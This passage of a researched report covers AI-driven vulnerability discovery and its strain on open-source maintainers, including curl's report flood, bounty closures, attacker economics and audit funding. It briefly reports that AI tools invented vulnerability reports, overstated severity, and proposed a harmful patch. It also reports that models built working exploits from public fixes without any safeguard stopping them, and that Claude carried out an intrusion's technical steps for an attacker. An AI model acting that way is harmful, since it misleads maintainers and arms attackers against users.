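Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, lost its bounty as a result. It had taken part since 2016 and has no budget of its own for rewards, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. The project still accepts reports through HackerOne but no longer pays for them. The money ran out at a busy time, as the OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports Node.js, reports that two major releases between December 2025 and March 2026 fixed 17 recorded flaws.

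The pause notice is still the latest version of the programme's policy. HackerOne's help pages now call the programme the Supply Chain Bounty Program and explain how companies can contribute, so HackerOne may intend to bring it back. But its staff have also moved on to a different approach. *Patch the Planet*, by Sherrets and Singh, describes an OpenAI-funded programme in which experts use AI to search selected critical open-source projects, check the findings and prepare tested fixes. HackerOne supplies the system for tracking reports.

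### Where the experts go

No published data seem to track individual researchers through these changes, so the evidence on where they have gone is mostly indirect. The clearest sign is that payouts favour hard targets and companies' own systems. When Google closed its open-source programme to most reports on October 1, it advised researchers to try its other programmes. It had seen a sharp rise in automated reports, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*).

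Researchers may not follow that advice, since few moved between Google's programmes when rewards rose in 2024. Some could turn to private work instead.

Programs that cut pay probably lose few reports but many good ones. If researchers respond to a cut as they responded to Google's increase in 2024, halving a reward would lose about a tenth of all reports and about two thirds of the exceptional ones, though the second figure is very uncertain. Stenberg has said that even a lower reward puts off some highly skilled professionals, which is consistent with this but is only one maintainer's impression. GitHub's invited group should limit the loss because proven researchers keep the high rates, although skilled newcomers have to accept the low ones first.

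The loss of paid security research is much better documented for open source. Nextcloud, which makes self-hosted file-sharing software, paused its bounty in April 2026 because of poor reports. Stenberg (2026) confirms in *curl security moves again* that curl went back to taking reports through HackerOne but still pays nothing. Google had already withdrawn money and credit that spring for flaws in its less important open-source projects.

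Google still pays up to $31,337 for weaknesses in how it builds and distributes its open-source code, such as exposed passwords for publishing new versions. It also pays $100 to $15,000 for security improvements that have stayed in an open-source project for a month.

Neglected critical projects lost little directly, because most never had a bounty. The Internet Bug Bounty gave priority to widely used projects with responsive maintainers. It also required projects to publish a policy for receiving reports and have a way to issue security notices, so a library whose only maintainer had stopped answering email could not have joined. The loss falls on projects like Node.js, which are well run but have no money of their own.

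AI companies now provide far more searching than those bounties ever paid for. Anthropic's scan alone had sent 5,087 reports to open-source projects by November, while the Internet Bug Bounty rewarded thousands of flaws over more than a decade. But different people now choose which software is searched. Researchers and companies could nominate projects for the Internet Bug Bounty, and HackerOne considered any project that at least three of them nominated. In Patch the Planet, the partners choose projects together with maintainers, so a project that nobody maintains is again unlikely to be chosen.

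## Who fixes the vulnerabilities that AI finds?

The job of fixing vulnerabilities that AI finds falls mostly to the same maintainers who did it before AI auditors existed. AI has made flaws much easier to find and demonstrate, and sometimes easier to fix. But someone who knows the software still has to decide whether a report matters, approve the change and release it, and the number of reports is growing far faster than the number of people who can do this. By November 2026, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

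### After a report arrives

CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, expects the large number of flaws found by AI to overwhelm one stage of the work after another. Many projects already can't keep up with triage. Kubernetes, which has better procedures than most, is starting to fall behind on writing and releasing fixes as well. The table gives a rough judgement of how AI has changed each step so far.

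| Step | Effect of AI on the work |
|---|---|
| Reproduce the flaw | Much less work, because reports often include code that triggers it |
| Decide whether it is a vulnerability, and how severe | Little saving, because AI tools often get this wrong |
| Check for duplicates | More work, because many people run the same tools |
| Write and test a fix | Some saving, but someone who knows the code has to check it |
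| Release the fix | No clear saving, and projects need more releases |
| Carry the fix to older versions | Little evidence of a saving yet |
| Get users to update | No clear saving |

Reproducing a flaw used to be one of the hardest parts of a researcher's job, but it now takes "a prompt or two", according to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026). Some demonstrations that CNCF has seen copy a project's code into a new program and attack the copy, which is easier for a model than attacking the real software. When the copy crashes, the maintainer still doesn't know whether an attacker could reach the flaw in practice.

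Deciding whether a report matters usually takes longest. At curl, this takes hours to days per report, and more for the better reports, according to Stenberg's slides for a talk in October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). Once the team has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick. The slides also include an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would take $128,000 worth of engineers' time, about 400 times the cost of the scan. Contrast Security sells security tools, so it has a reason to pick a striking case, but half an hour is short by curl's standards.

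A project can save some of this time by publishing a threat model, a list of the attacks it tries to prevent. For example, if only administrators can run a program, their ability to do damage with it is not a vulnerability. CNCF suggests giving a language model the threat model and the report, and asking which part of the threat model the reported problem violates. That should filter out some weak reports with little effort, although a maintainer has to keep the threat model up to date.

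AI has made duplicates harder to deal with. Curl now gets very detailed reports of the same flaw from different people who ran similar tools. Each release also brings a new round of reports, because researchers feed the published fixes to their models and look for similar mistakes in nearby code.

### Invented reports, then real ones

Curl has the best public record of how these reports affect a project, because Stenberg writes about them almost every week. It is also unusually well run. According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), its security team had seven experienced maintainers in September 2025 and sent a first reply within an hour on average. More than 30 billion devices use curl, and SecurityWeek quotes the AI security company Aisle as saying that curl's easy bugs "are long gone". Most projects would cope worse with the same number of reports, though most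 would also receive fewer.

| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About two a week | About 15% |
| 2025 | Three or four a week by September | Under 5% |
| April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% |
| May 2026 | More than one a day | No figure |
| Late October 2026 | About ten a day for several days | No figure |
| November 5, 2026 | 45 at once, from Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 11% |

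Many of the reports in 2025 were made up. Stenberg's slides describe one that named a nonexistent function and included a fake debugging session for a crash that never happened. In the last week of the year, the team received nine reports and confirmed one, according to Stenberg's weekly email of December 27. Some of the others took a long time to disprove, and the longest was 736 lines.

Curl ended its bug bounty on January 31, 2026. Since 2019 it had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, about $1,150 each, so the programme had worked well until the invented reports arrived. In February Stenberg noted that he was getting fewer reports, but some were still invented, though nobody could earn money from them any more.

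Then the reports improved. When curl went back to HackerOne in March, it received more reports than ever, and most were good (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Better AI models are a likelier cause than the end of curl's bounty. When Stenberg asked on social media, people from 27 other projects, including Wireshark and the Linux kernel, described the same change, and those projects didn't all drop a bounty that winter.

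Good reports make more work for maintainers than the bad ones did. Between 2025 and April 2026, the number of reports roughly doubled and the confirmed share at least tripled, so confirmed vulnerabilities rose about sixfold. A maintainer can close an invented report as soon as someone recognizes it, but a real vulnerability needs a fix, a test, a CVE record and a notice listing the affected versions. Another 43% or so of the year's reports described ordinary bugs, which also need fixing.

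By May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. Stenberg also mentions that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours. Curl received 18 reports on one public holiday that month, which he compares to two months' worth in 2024. In September he cleared the queue, confirmed thirteen vulnerabilities and wrote the notices for all of them. By the end of that week, half a dozen new reports were waiting.

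Most of the new findings are minor, but on September 15 an Anthropic researcher used the company's scanner to find a serious flaw in how curl uploads data over HTTP/2, a common version of the web's transfer protocol. A malicious server could make curl use memory it had already freed, and under rare conditions could run its own code on the user's machine. Stenberg calls it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. The security team confirmed it within hours and cut the release cycle from eight weeks to six.

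Users still had to wait until October 14 for the fix, 29 days after the report. Stenberg didn't want to cause new mistakes by hurrying, and the same release fixed more than 20 other vulnerabilities. The fix for this serious flaw spent most of the month waiting for a safe release, and finding flaws faster doesn't shorten that wait.

### How curl kept up

In July 2026 curl stopped taking vulnerability reports for the whole month. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, reports that the maintainers felt relief within days and went back to features and old code they had neglected. No emergency came up. Paying customers still got support during the break, so worried companies had a reason to sign up, but none did. Stenberg concludes that they weren't worried, but they may have expected the maintainers to be back in August and seen no need to pay.

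The OpenJS Foundation, which publishes CVE records for many JavaScript projects, followed with a three-week pause in September and October. Unpaid volunteers do most of the triage and fixes for these projects, according to Gascón (2026) in *Newsletter #017*. The foundation published 34 records in September, its busiest month so far, even though it closed on the 17th. It had no emergency during the pause either, but two pauses without one don't prove that pausing is safe, since an attack may take months to come to light.

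Ten reports a day in October led curl to make a bigger change. Since October 26, reporters have had to file flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of submissions in recent years fell into those two classes. He doesn't expect each report to take less work, but he thinks more people might share it. The drawback is that attackers can read about a flaw weeks before a release fixes it.

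Curl can't simply dismiss the minor flaws, because if it refuses a CVE record for a real vulnerability, another organisation can issue one through the CVE Program's appeals process. So Stenberg is setting a stricter standard for what counts as a vulnerability. AI models often find odd sequences of curl's many options that produce unexpected results but that no real program would use, and curl now treats more of these as ordinary bugs.

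This casts doubt on Open Source Security's argument that open-source projects, unlike companies, have little reason to argue over severity because fixing the flaw and moving on is easier. That may be true of a project that gets one report a month. But when a project gets ten a day, every record it refuses spares its team a notice and thousands of downstream users an alert.

The 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner were a test of the new approach. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the final count: five low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three reports that weren't bugs, and one that recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have created the vulnerability it described.

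Curl fixed 30 of the 41 real problems within two weeks, but probably few users had ever run into any of the 41, and the work took time away from things users had asked for. Stenberg says the project may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

### Who judges severity

Severity usually decides which reports people read first, so wrong ratings can leave a dangerous flaw waiting behind harmless ones. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) studied how well language models rate severity. They collected 4,281 public bounty reports and tested eight models on 240 of them, comparing the models' ratings with the scores that vendors and researchers had agreed on. They used most of the other reports to train smaller models.

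A fixed formula computes a CVSS score from eight judgements, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much data the attack exposes. The best model and prompt put just under 50% of the reports in the right severity class, compared with 39% for answering "medium" every time. Extra training raised one small model to 56%, but the team chose the training settings using the same 240 reports, so that figure is optimistic.

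The models mostly erred by overrating severity. Every combination of model and prompt scored at least 45% of the reports too high. When the prompt included one worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. Feng and colleagues explain that one plausible route to serious damage is enough for a high score, while a low score needs evidence that no worse route exists, which reports rarely contain. Researchers also tend to earn more for severe flaws, so their reports dwell on the harm a flaw could cause.

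One report showed that a user of some software could change an account's email address without entering the password. A newer model inferred that this would let an attacker take over the account, a claim not in the report, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the team rewrote the report to separate what the researcher had observed from what might follow, the model scored the flaw 4.2.

These results probably understate what current tools can do, because the eight models include GPT-4o and nothing from 2026. The human ratings are also unreliable. Feng and colleagues looked closely at four reports, and three of them had two published ratings that disagreed. The evidence from newer tools is mixed. Anthropic's scanner rated 44 of its 45 curl findings as low severity and one as medium, so it hardly exaggerated their severity, but it mislabeled ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities.

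Even perfect CVSS ratings would leave a problem, because CVSS rates each flaw separately and attackers can combine them. In an article about Microsoft's triage, ProPublica quotes Vinh Nguyen's warning that a chain of four low-level flaws can be as serious as one high-severity flaw. Models such as Mythos can build these chains. A maintainer who fixes severe flaws first and never reaches the rest may therefore leave enough flaws for a serious attack, but most teams can't fix everything.

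### Checking reports before maintainers see them

In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft did the triage themselves, turning thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, about 95% of the findings never reached a maintainer.

The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicate findings. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining flaw by hand and worked out a way to fix it, spending about two days on each project.

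By November 15 the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release. A maintainer of ImageMagick, which edits and converts images, said it used to take 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a security report. The suggested fixes made the work much faster.

A 56% repair rate is far above the 12% for Anthropic's reports as a whole, but the projects are very different. The six are AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty, well-known projects that are supported by GitHub's security fund and have maintainers who reply. Microsoft had similar success with the Linux kernel, which has many paid developers. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) reports that developers had merged fixes for 38 (64%) of the 59 flaws Microsoft reported with AI help. Neither result is much of a guide to what would happen in a library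 maintained by one overworked volunteer.

Checking looks manageable for a large company. If two days means two days of one person's time, the seven researchers would need about nine months to do the same for the 680 projects that Anthropic has reported flaws to. If all seven spent two days on each project, they would need more than five years. Either way, the maintainers would still have to approve and release the fixes, and a Netty maintainer told the pilot's organisers that repair now depends entirely on maintainers' limited time.

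That time also goes on reading code changes that other people propose. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Respondents from projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that close to a third of incoming code changes were low quality or AI-generated, compared with about a quarter across all projects. The survey covers code changes, not vulnerability reports, and it counts low-quality changes together with AI-generated ones that may be good.

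The work still falls on the same maintainers. Large projects have more contributors, but they also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews, and their maintainers now worry most about burnout. Three in four maintainers in the survey use AI to help vet submissions. People who use AI say it cuts review time by more than 40%, but one in five developers say it slows them down on the hardest tasks.

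Curl has seen the same rise, and in October it cut the number of open proposed changes allowed per person to two, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 24. This matters for security because an AI-written fix from an outsider is also a code change that a maintainer has to read.

### Fixes that never reach users

Projects usually develop new code on a main branch and keep separate branches for released versions. When maintainers fix a flaw on the main branch, they also have to copy the fix to each released version they still support, which is called backporting.

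Many maintainers fix a vulnerability on the main branch but forget to carry the fix to the latest release. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) interviews a researcher at Orca Security who scans public projects for these missing fixes. Such a gap can be worse than an undiscovered flaw because the fix is in the project's public history, often labelled with the number of the security notice. An attacker can read what was wrong and attack anyone running the released version.

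Nisimi says his results are "in the thousands" but doesn't say how many of them maintainers have confirmed. He blames small teams that put their effort into features and either never automate backporting or set it up and don't use it. The maintainers mostly knew they were fixing a vulnerability. AI may be able to save the most repair work on backporting, because maintainers could use the same search as attackers to find missing fixes, and copying an existing fix is more mechanical than inventing one.

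Stenberg already sells patched older versions of curl to companies that can't easily move to the newest one. Everyone else has to upgrade or go without the fixes. In September he released over 100 patches for three old versions. In the week before the October release, he copied the fixes for 24 vulnerabilities into three older versions, which took up to 72 patches.

Some users can't tell which program installed their copy of a library. In 2026 a large American power company asked the curl team to update a copy of curl's library that the company's scanner had found in a Windows system folder. The team had to refuse. Stenberg explains that thousands of Windows programs install their own copy, and only the maker of the program that installed this one knew how to replace it without breaking something. The team had fixed the publicly known flaws in that file, but the company couldn't use the fixes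 until it found out which program the file belonged to.

Software versions past the end of their supported life get no official fixes. HeroDevs' *How AI Broke Open Source Security* (2026) calls them the most exposed code that organisations run. HeroDevs sells support for such versions, so it has an interest in saying this, and old code isn't always the most dangerous, because some of it runs where attackers can't reach it. But a flaw that an AI auditor finds in the current version may also exist in older ones, and the notice about the fix then describes a weakness that people on unsupported versions can't repair.

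### Flaws that nobody will fix

The hardest case is a project that no longer has an active maintainer. When researchers sent fuzzing reports to mjs and yasm, nobody dealt with them. An AI auditor could send better reports, but such a project would still have nobody to act on them. The finder then has to keep the flaw secret or publish it without a fix.

Publishing helps only if enough users protect themselves, for example by removing the library or turning off the feature. Let *p*₀ be the chance that attackers use the flaw if it stays secret, *p*₁ the chance if someone publishes it, and *s* the share of users who protect themselves after reading about it. Publishing then reduces the expected harm if

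(1 − *s*) × *p*₁ < *p*₀

Suppose publishing raises the chance of an attack from 1% to 5%. More than 80% of users would have to act before publication did any good, and the power company's experience suggests that few could. But if attackers also have AI auditors and are quite likely to find the flaw themselves, *p*₀ might be 4%, and only a little over 20% of users would have to act. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that easier searching weakens the case for secrecy. Finding flaws in abandoned software mainly informs attackers if they weren't going to look there themselves, which was a safer assumption before AI auditors existed.

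AI could also write the fixes. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that the tools are now good enough to speed up repairs in understaffed projects. ReversingLabs quotes Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who sees part of AI's real value in writing and testing fixes faster, with humans checking them for a while yet. It also quotes Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, who thinks the biggest difficulty is getting maintainers to triage and test the fixes AI proposes.

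The evidence from curl is closer to Ellis's view. Many of the scanner's reports came with a suggested patch, and a few of those were almost exactly right. More often, a maintainer had to work through the long explanation and write the fix. A patch that is 80% right still helps a maintainer who can spot the errors, but a company that relies on an abandoned library may have nobody who can.

Even a perfect patch needs a maintainer to accept it. Without one, each Linux distribution and each company that ships the library would have to apply the patch to its own copy. Large organisations can do that, but most users of a small library would never hear of the patch. Someone new could take over the project instead, but that is how Jia Tan got into xz-utils, and AI now lets any stranger produce useful-looking patches in an afternoon. A project that accepts AI-written fixes from people it doesn't know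 needs someone able to check them, and an abandoned project has no one to do that.

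## Do cheaper attacks change which software is at risk?

So far, cheaper attacks have probably put more organisations at risk without much changing which software attackers exploit. The attacks that defenders noticed in 2026 still relied mostly on known weaknesses and widely used products. In theory, AI makes programs with few users worth attacking for the first time, but defenders are least likely to notice attacks on such programs.

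### Why attackers ignored obscure software

Attackers have limited time and money, just as researchers do. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe the choice facing a criminal who wants to make money:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack

Much of the cost of attacking a program doesn't depend on how many people use it, because somebody has to learn how the program works before they can find a flaw in it. Popular programs cost more to attack because experts have already removed the easy flaws, but a program with 10 million users doesn't cost a thousand times more to attack than one with 10,000. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if the initial work costs even $1,000, a criminal needs at least several thousand possible victims to expect a profit.

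Obscure software is therefore partly protected because it is unprofitable to attack, even if it is full of flaws. Honest researchers also have less reason to examine programs that criminals ignore.

The prices brokers offer fit this model. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense reportedly offered up to $7 million for ways to break into iPhones and up to $3 million for Chrome, according to Pesoli and colleagues. The model doesn't cover spies, who may attack a program with a few hundred users if their targets use it.

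### A test on little-used browser extensions

A language model can read an unfamiliar program for very little money, which lowers the part of an attack's cost that doesn't depend on how many people use the program. Carlini and colleagues argue that some programs will then be profitable to attack only with a model. Those programs probably contain many flaws that nobody has looked for.

A model's mistakes also hurt attackers less than defenders. If 10% of attacks fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about 10% of the value, whereas a maintainer may spend hours disproving each false report.

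To test the idea, the team chose 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users and little code. They gave the code to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and asked it to describe any vulnerability it found. The model reported flaws in 54 extensions. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of high severity and 16 of medium. Only two of the 19 would let one user attack another.

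The computing cost $270, or $90 for each high-severity flaw. The team still judged that such attacks would be unprofitable, because the average bounty for a similar flaw was only $501 at companies with millions of users. The cost of human labour is a stronger reason, because the model couldn't build working attacks and people had to do all the checking. If checking each of the 54 reports took an hour at $100 an hour, each high-severity flaw would cost about $1,890, and an attacker would need to make nearly $2 from every user of an extension with 1,000 users to break even.

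The team reported the flaws to the extensions' developers, but only one replied and fixed the problem. A criminal who found the other flaws could probably have used them for a long time.

### What has changed since 2025

The human labour has changed most. Systems like Unit 42's now build and test the attacks without help, and the same ability has reached models that criminals can run themselves. GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. It came out four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues cite a comparison in which it completed 12% of 410 attempted attacks, against 14% for Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a slightly longer delay from benchmark scores.

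Attackers also need less skill. Lawfare describes an intrusion in which the attacker typed vague instructions and let Claude work out the technical steps. The models involved were no longer the most advanced available.

So the technical condition in Carlini and colleagues' argument now holds, at least for simple flaws. But an attack can be profitable without being the one a criminal would choose. Suppose an attacker makes $1 from every user of a program, and the costs are as follows:

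| | Popular program, 1,000,000 users | Obscure program, 2,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the attack with skilled labour | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit with skilled labour | $950,000 | −$8,000 |
| Cost of the attack with cheap models | $5,000 | $100 |
| Profit with cheap models | $995,000 | $1,900 |

With cheap models, attacking the obscure program makes a small profit instead of a loss, but attacking the popular one still earns over 500 times as much. An attacker who can manage only a few attacks at a time does better with popular software. If attacks run almost by themselves, the same attacker could spend $100,000 attacking a thousand obscure programs and earn $1.9 million. Whether attackers spread out therefore depends on how much of their own time each attack takes, including the time spent collecting the money.

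Attackers also have easier ways in than finding new flaws. Pesoli and colleagues point out that they can use stolen passwords, deceptive emails or flaws that are already public. In the breaches that Verizon studied for its 2025 report, attackers got in with stolen credentials in 22% of cases, by exploiting a flaw in 20% and through phishing in 16%. In Mandiant's figures for the same year, exploited flaws were well ahead, at 33%. Attackers don't need to find a new flaw to break into an organisation that hasn't installed last year's updates.

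### What the records of attacks show

VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 flaws that were first known to have been exploited in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the CVE records published in those months, down from 1.9% a year earlier and a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

The 1.4% doesn't measure the chance that attackers will use a given flaw, because some of the 495 flaws became public years before, and attackers may still use many of the flaws published in 2026. The percentage fell because CVE records rose 45% over the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose only 10%.

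Most measures of speed have also stayed level, as this table of findings from Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, and from Lbath and colleagues shows:

| Measure | Earlier | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication | 196 (2024), 194 (2025) | About 200 (first half) | Garrity |
| Share of newly exploited flaws that attackers used on or before publication day | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% (first half) | Garrity |
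| Median time from publication to first known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half) | Garrity |
| Median time from publication to CISA's list of exploited flaws, if listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 days (every year from 2022) | 2 to 5 days (records to mid-July) | Lbath and colleagues |
| Median time from publication to public attack code | 1 to 2 days (2020 to 2025) | 5 days | Lbath and colleagues |

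Only the third row suggests that attackers got faster. Part of that fall may come from the large increase in new records, because when far more of the known flaws are recent, more of the flaws that attackers exploit will be recent too. The second row varies from year to year. It was 23.6% in 2024, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), so the 2026 figure returns to the earlier level.

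Other companies report a sharp acceleration before 2026. Rapid7 (2026) found that confirmed exploitation of newly disclosed flaws with severity 7 or higher rose from 71 cases to 146 in 2025. Mandiant's average time from a fix to the first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Mandiant estimates minus seven days for 2025, so the first attack came a week before the fix on average. Most of that fall happened before AI systems could find flaws in real software, so cheap models can't be the main cause.

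Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the steady times. Defenders may have handled many more findings without slowing down, or attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale or in ways that the catalogues record. The public data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### More attacks, using old weaknesses

Those figures mostly stop in the summer, and the situation seems to have changed in the autumn. On November 3 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, though experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with vulnerability discoveries (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

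The attackers combined ready-made tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. In an earlier forecast for the period to 2027, the agency, the NCSC, said that AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes.

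VulnCheck's steady count of exploited flaws doesn't rule out a rise in attacks, because it includes each flaw once, whether attackers use it against ten organisations or ten thousand. The NCSC gave no total of attacks, so the size of the rise is uncertain. Its examples include forgotten access keys, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an AI agent can find in minutes. This suggests that attackers are reaching victims who used to be too small or too tedious to attack, while the software they target stays much the same.

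There is some evidence that attackers also target smaller software. Many of the website flaws in VulnCheck's count were in plugins for WordPress, the most common content management system. Plugins come from thousands of developers and many have few users, so they are the closest match in the records to Carlini and colleagues' browser extensions.

But the increase in exploited plugin flaws began in 2024, when three security companies started issuing many more CVE records for plugins, so better recording explains much of it. Plugins also share one platform, so attackers can reuse the same methods on thousands of them, which made them worth attacking before AI was cheap. Attackers have recently targeted new AI products too, many of them open-source, with 28 newly exploited flaws in the half-year.

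Recorded Future (2026) still ranked Microsoft first among vendors for exploited flaws in the first half of the year.

A move to obscure software would be slow to show up in these records. VulnCheck watches for attacks by putting vulnerable machines on the internet, so it can only catch attacks on products it has chosen to install. It saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws on these machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of the 61 in its catalogue. If two organisations that specialise in this work overlap so little on common products, both could easily miss an attack on a program with 800 users, which might not have a CVE record at all.

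### The days after a fix becomes public

The case for faster updating is stronger than the case for a shift to obscure software. The patch gap is the time between developers publishing a fix in their code and releasing the update containing it. Attackers used to need considerable skill to turn a published fix into an attack within that time.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested how much skill it now takes to build an attack from a published fix. They gave GLM 5.3 the information that was public when each of six Firefox versions came out between September 17 and October 26. The model built a working attack on all six, using about $1,000 of computing for each. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards stopped it.

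The $1,000 excludes setting up the experiment, and the team spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total. A similar sum spent on Chrome produced no successful attack. Attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27. The team makes no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

The study shows what an attacker could do, but the summer's data show no sign that many were doing it. The result fits an earlier one from Anthropic, whose Mythos Preview model built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes and 8 of 21 Windows kernel fixes. Microsoft doesn't publish the Windows source code, so keeping code secret seems to give limited protection.

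Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, so their gap is shorter than that of most software but still longer than 48 hours. Users then have to install the update. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which silent automatic updates took 27 days to reach half of the vulnerable machines, and manual updates took 41. CISA's latest directive recommends fixing the most urgent flaws in as little as three days.

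The gap can be far longer in small open-source projects, where maintainers sometimes fix the main version but never apply the fix to the version people use.

### What this means for choosing audits

If attackers stay with known flaws in common products, an extra hour spent installing updates probably prevents more harm than an extra hour of auditing. Attackers recently used only 1–2% of published flaws. An auditor can't tell in advance which ones they will use, but someone installing updates can start with the flaws already being used. If attackers move to less common software, past attacks become a poor guide to which flaws they will use next, because flaws in obscure programs went unused when attacking those programs wasn't worthwhile.

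The 2026 evidence fairly clearly favours the first possibility for attacks that people have detected. It is much weaker as a forecast, because the cheap open models are only months old, the NCSC saw attacks rise only from September, and the catalogues are least reliable for the software in question.

Carlini and colleagues' argument also applies differently to neglected critical projects than to browser extensions. A widely used but neglected library already has many potential victims, so attacking it could be profitable even before attacks became cheaper. Some of these libraries were protected because attackers had to find out how each product uses them, since a flaw in a library is dangerous only where an attacker can reach it. Models now do much of that work, as they did in Unit 42's survey of packages and the applications that use them.

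Auditing old, widely installed libraries is more urgent than the size of their projects or their record of past attacks would suggest. The case for auditing programs with a few hundred users is much weaker, but it would be stronger if investigators began tracing real break-ins to previously unknown flaws in such programs.

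## What could direct AI audits to neglected software?

To direct AI audits to neglected software, someone would have to use data to choose projects that are widely used but have been little searched for vulnerabilities, then pay for fixes as well as reports. Several schemes do part of this, but none does all of it on a large scale. Most choose among projects that apply, which favours those with a well-known name, an organisation behind them or a maintainer with spare time.

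### Donated searches and paid audits

AI companies mainly contribute free use of their models. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing, along with $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a further $35 million in credits that followed in August. These go to organisations that help maintainers, beginning with a few large pilot grants. Credits can pay for models to read code, but not for the time maintainers spend checking patches.

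Other offers require an application. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* asks organisations and maintainers what they protect, but does not guarantee them credits. Mithani's *Open Defense Initiative* offers credits from the security company depthfirst to people who can prove that they maintain a widely deployed project, and FFmpeg has signed up. A library whose maintainer has left has nobody who would qualify.

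Patch the Planet, the OpenAI-funded programme, adds experts to AI audits. It offers each selected project a week of an engineer's time, including patches, according to Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*. In early November, *From the maintainers* listed 72 codebases, 2,055 reported issues and 472 accepted patches. The repair rate of 23% is about twice the rate for Anthropic's reports, although the issues aren't all vulnerabilities. The first participants OpenAI named were mostly famous projects, including curl, Python and Go. The programme can still reach neglected code inside a famous project, as one maintainer liked that the work began with a conversation about which parts of the code had received the least attention.

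The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit, hires security firms to audit open-source software. OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists $2.8 million, 24 published audits, 49 projects and 231 findings. Maintainers fixed all 50 findings of medium severity or worse, compared with 12% for Anthropic's reports. One likely reason for the difference is that OSTIF's projects had agreed to an audit whose price covered fixes. The number of findings per project doesn't explain it, because OSTIF's audits averaged about five and Anthropic sent about seven. Auditors also usually publish after maintainers have had time to fix the problems, which raises OSTIF's figure.

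OSTIF's weakness is that it depends on sponsors, who tend to pay for audits of software they know. Two organisations that support Bitcoin's developers paid for an audit of Bitcoin Core, and CNCF paid for one of Kubernetes. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid $642,000 for nine audits in 2024 and 2025, according to OSTIF's *Report on Open Source Security Audits 2024-2025* (2026). The audits of curl and two related networking libraries produced only five informational notes, while the audit of Logback, a logging library for Java, found a critical flaw. The agency also paid for work on GNU libmicrohttpd2, a small web-server library, where the auditors found a high-severity flaw and connected the project to OSS-Fuzz.

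### Grants for repair

Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund financed by AI and cloud companies, put $5.8 million into 14 projects in 2025 and completed over 60 audits and other engagements, according to OpenSSF. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that seven companies were contributing another $12.5 million, which Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage together.

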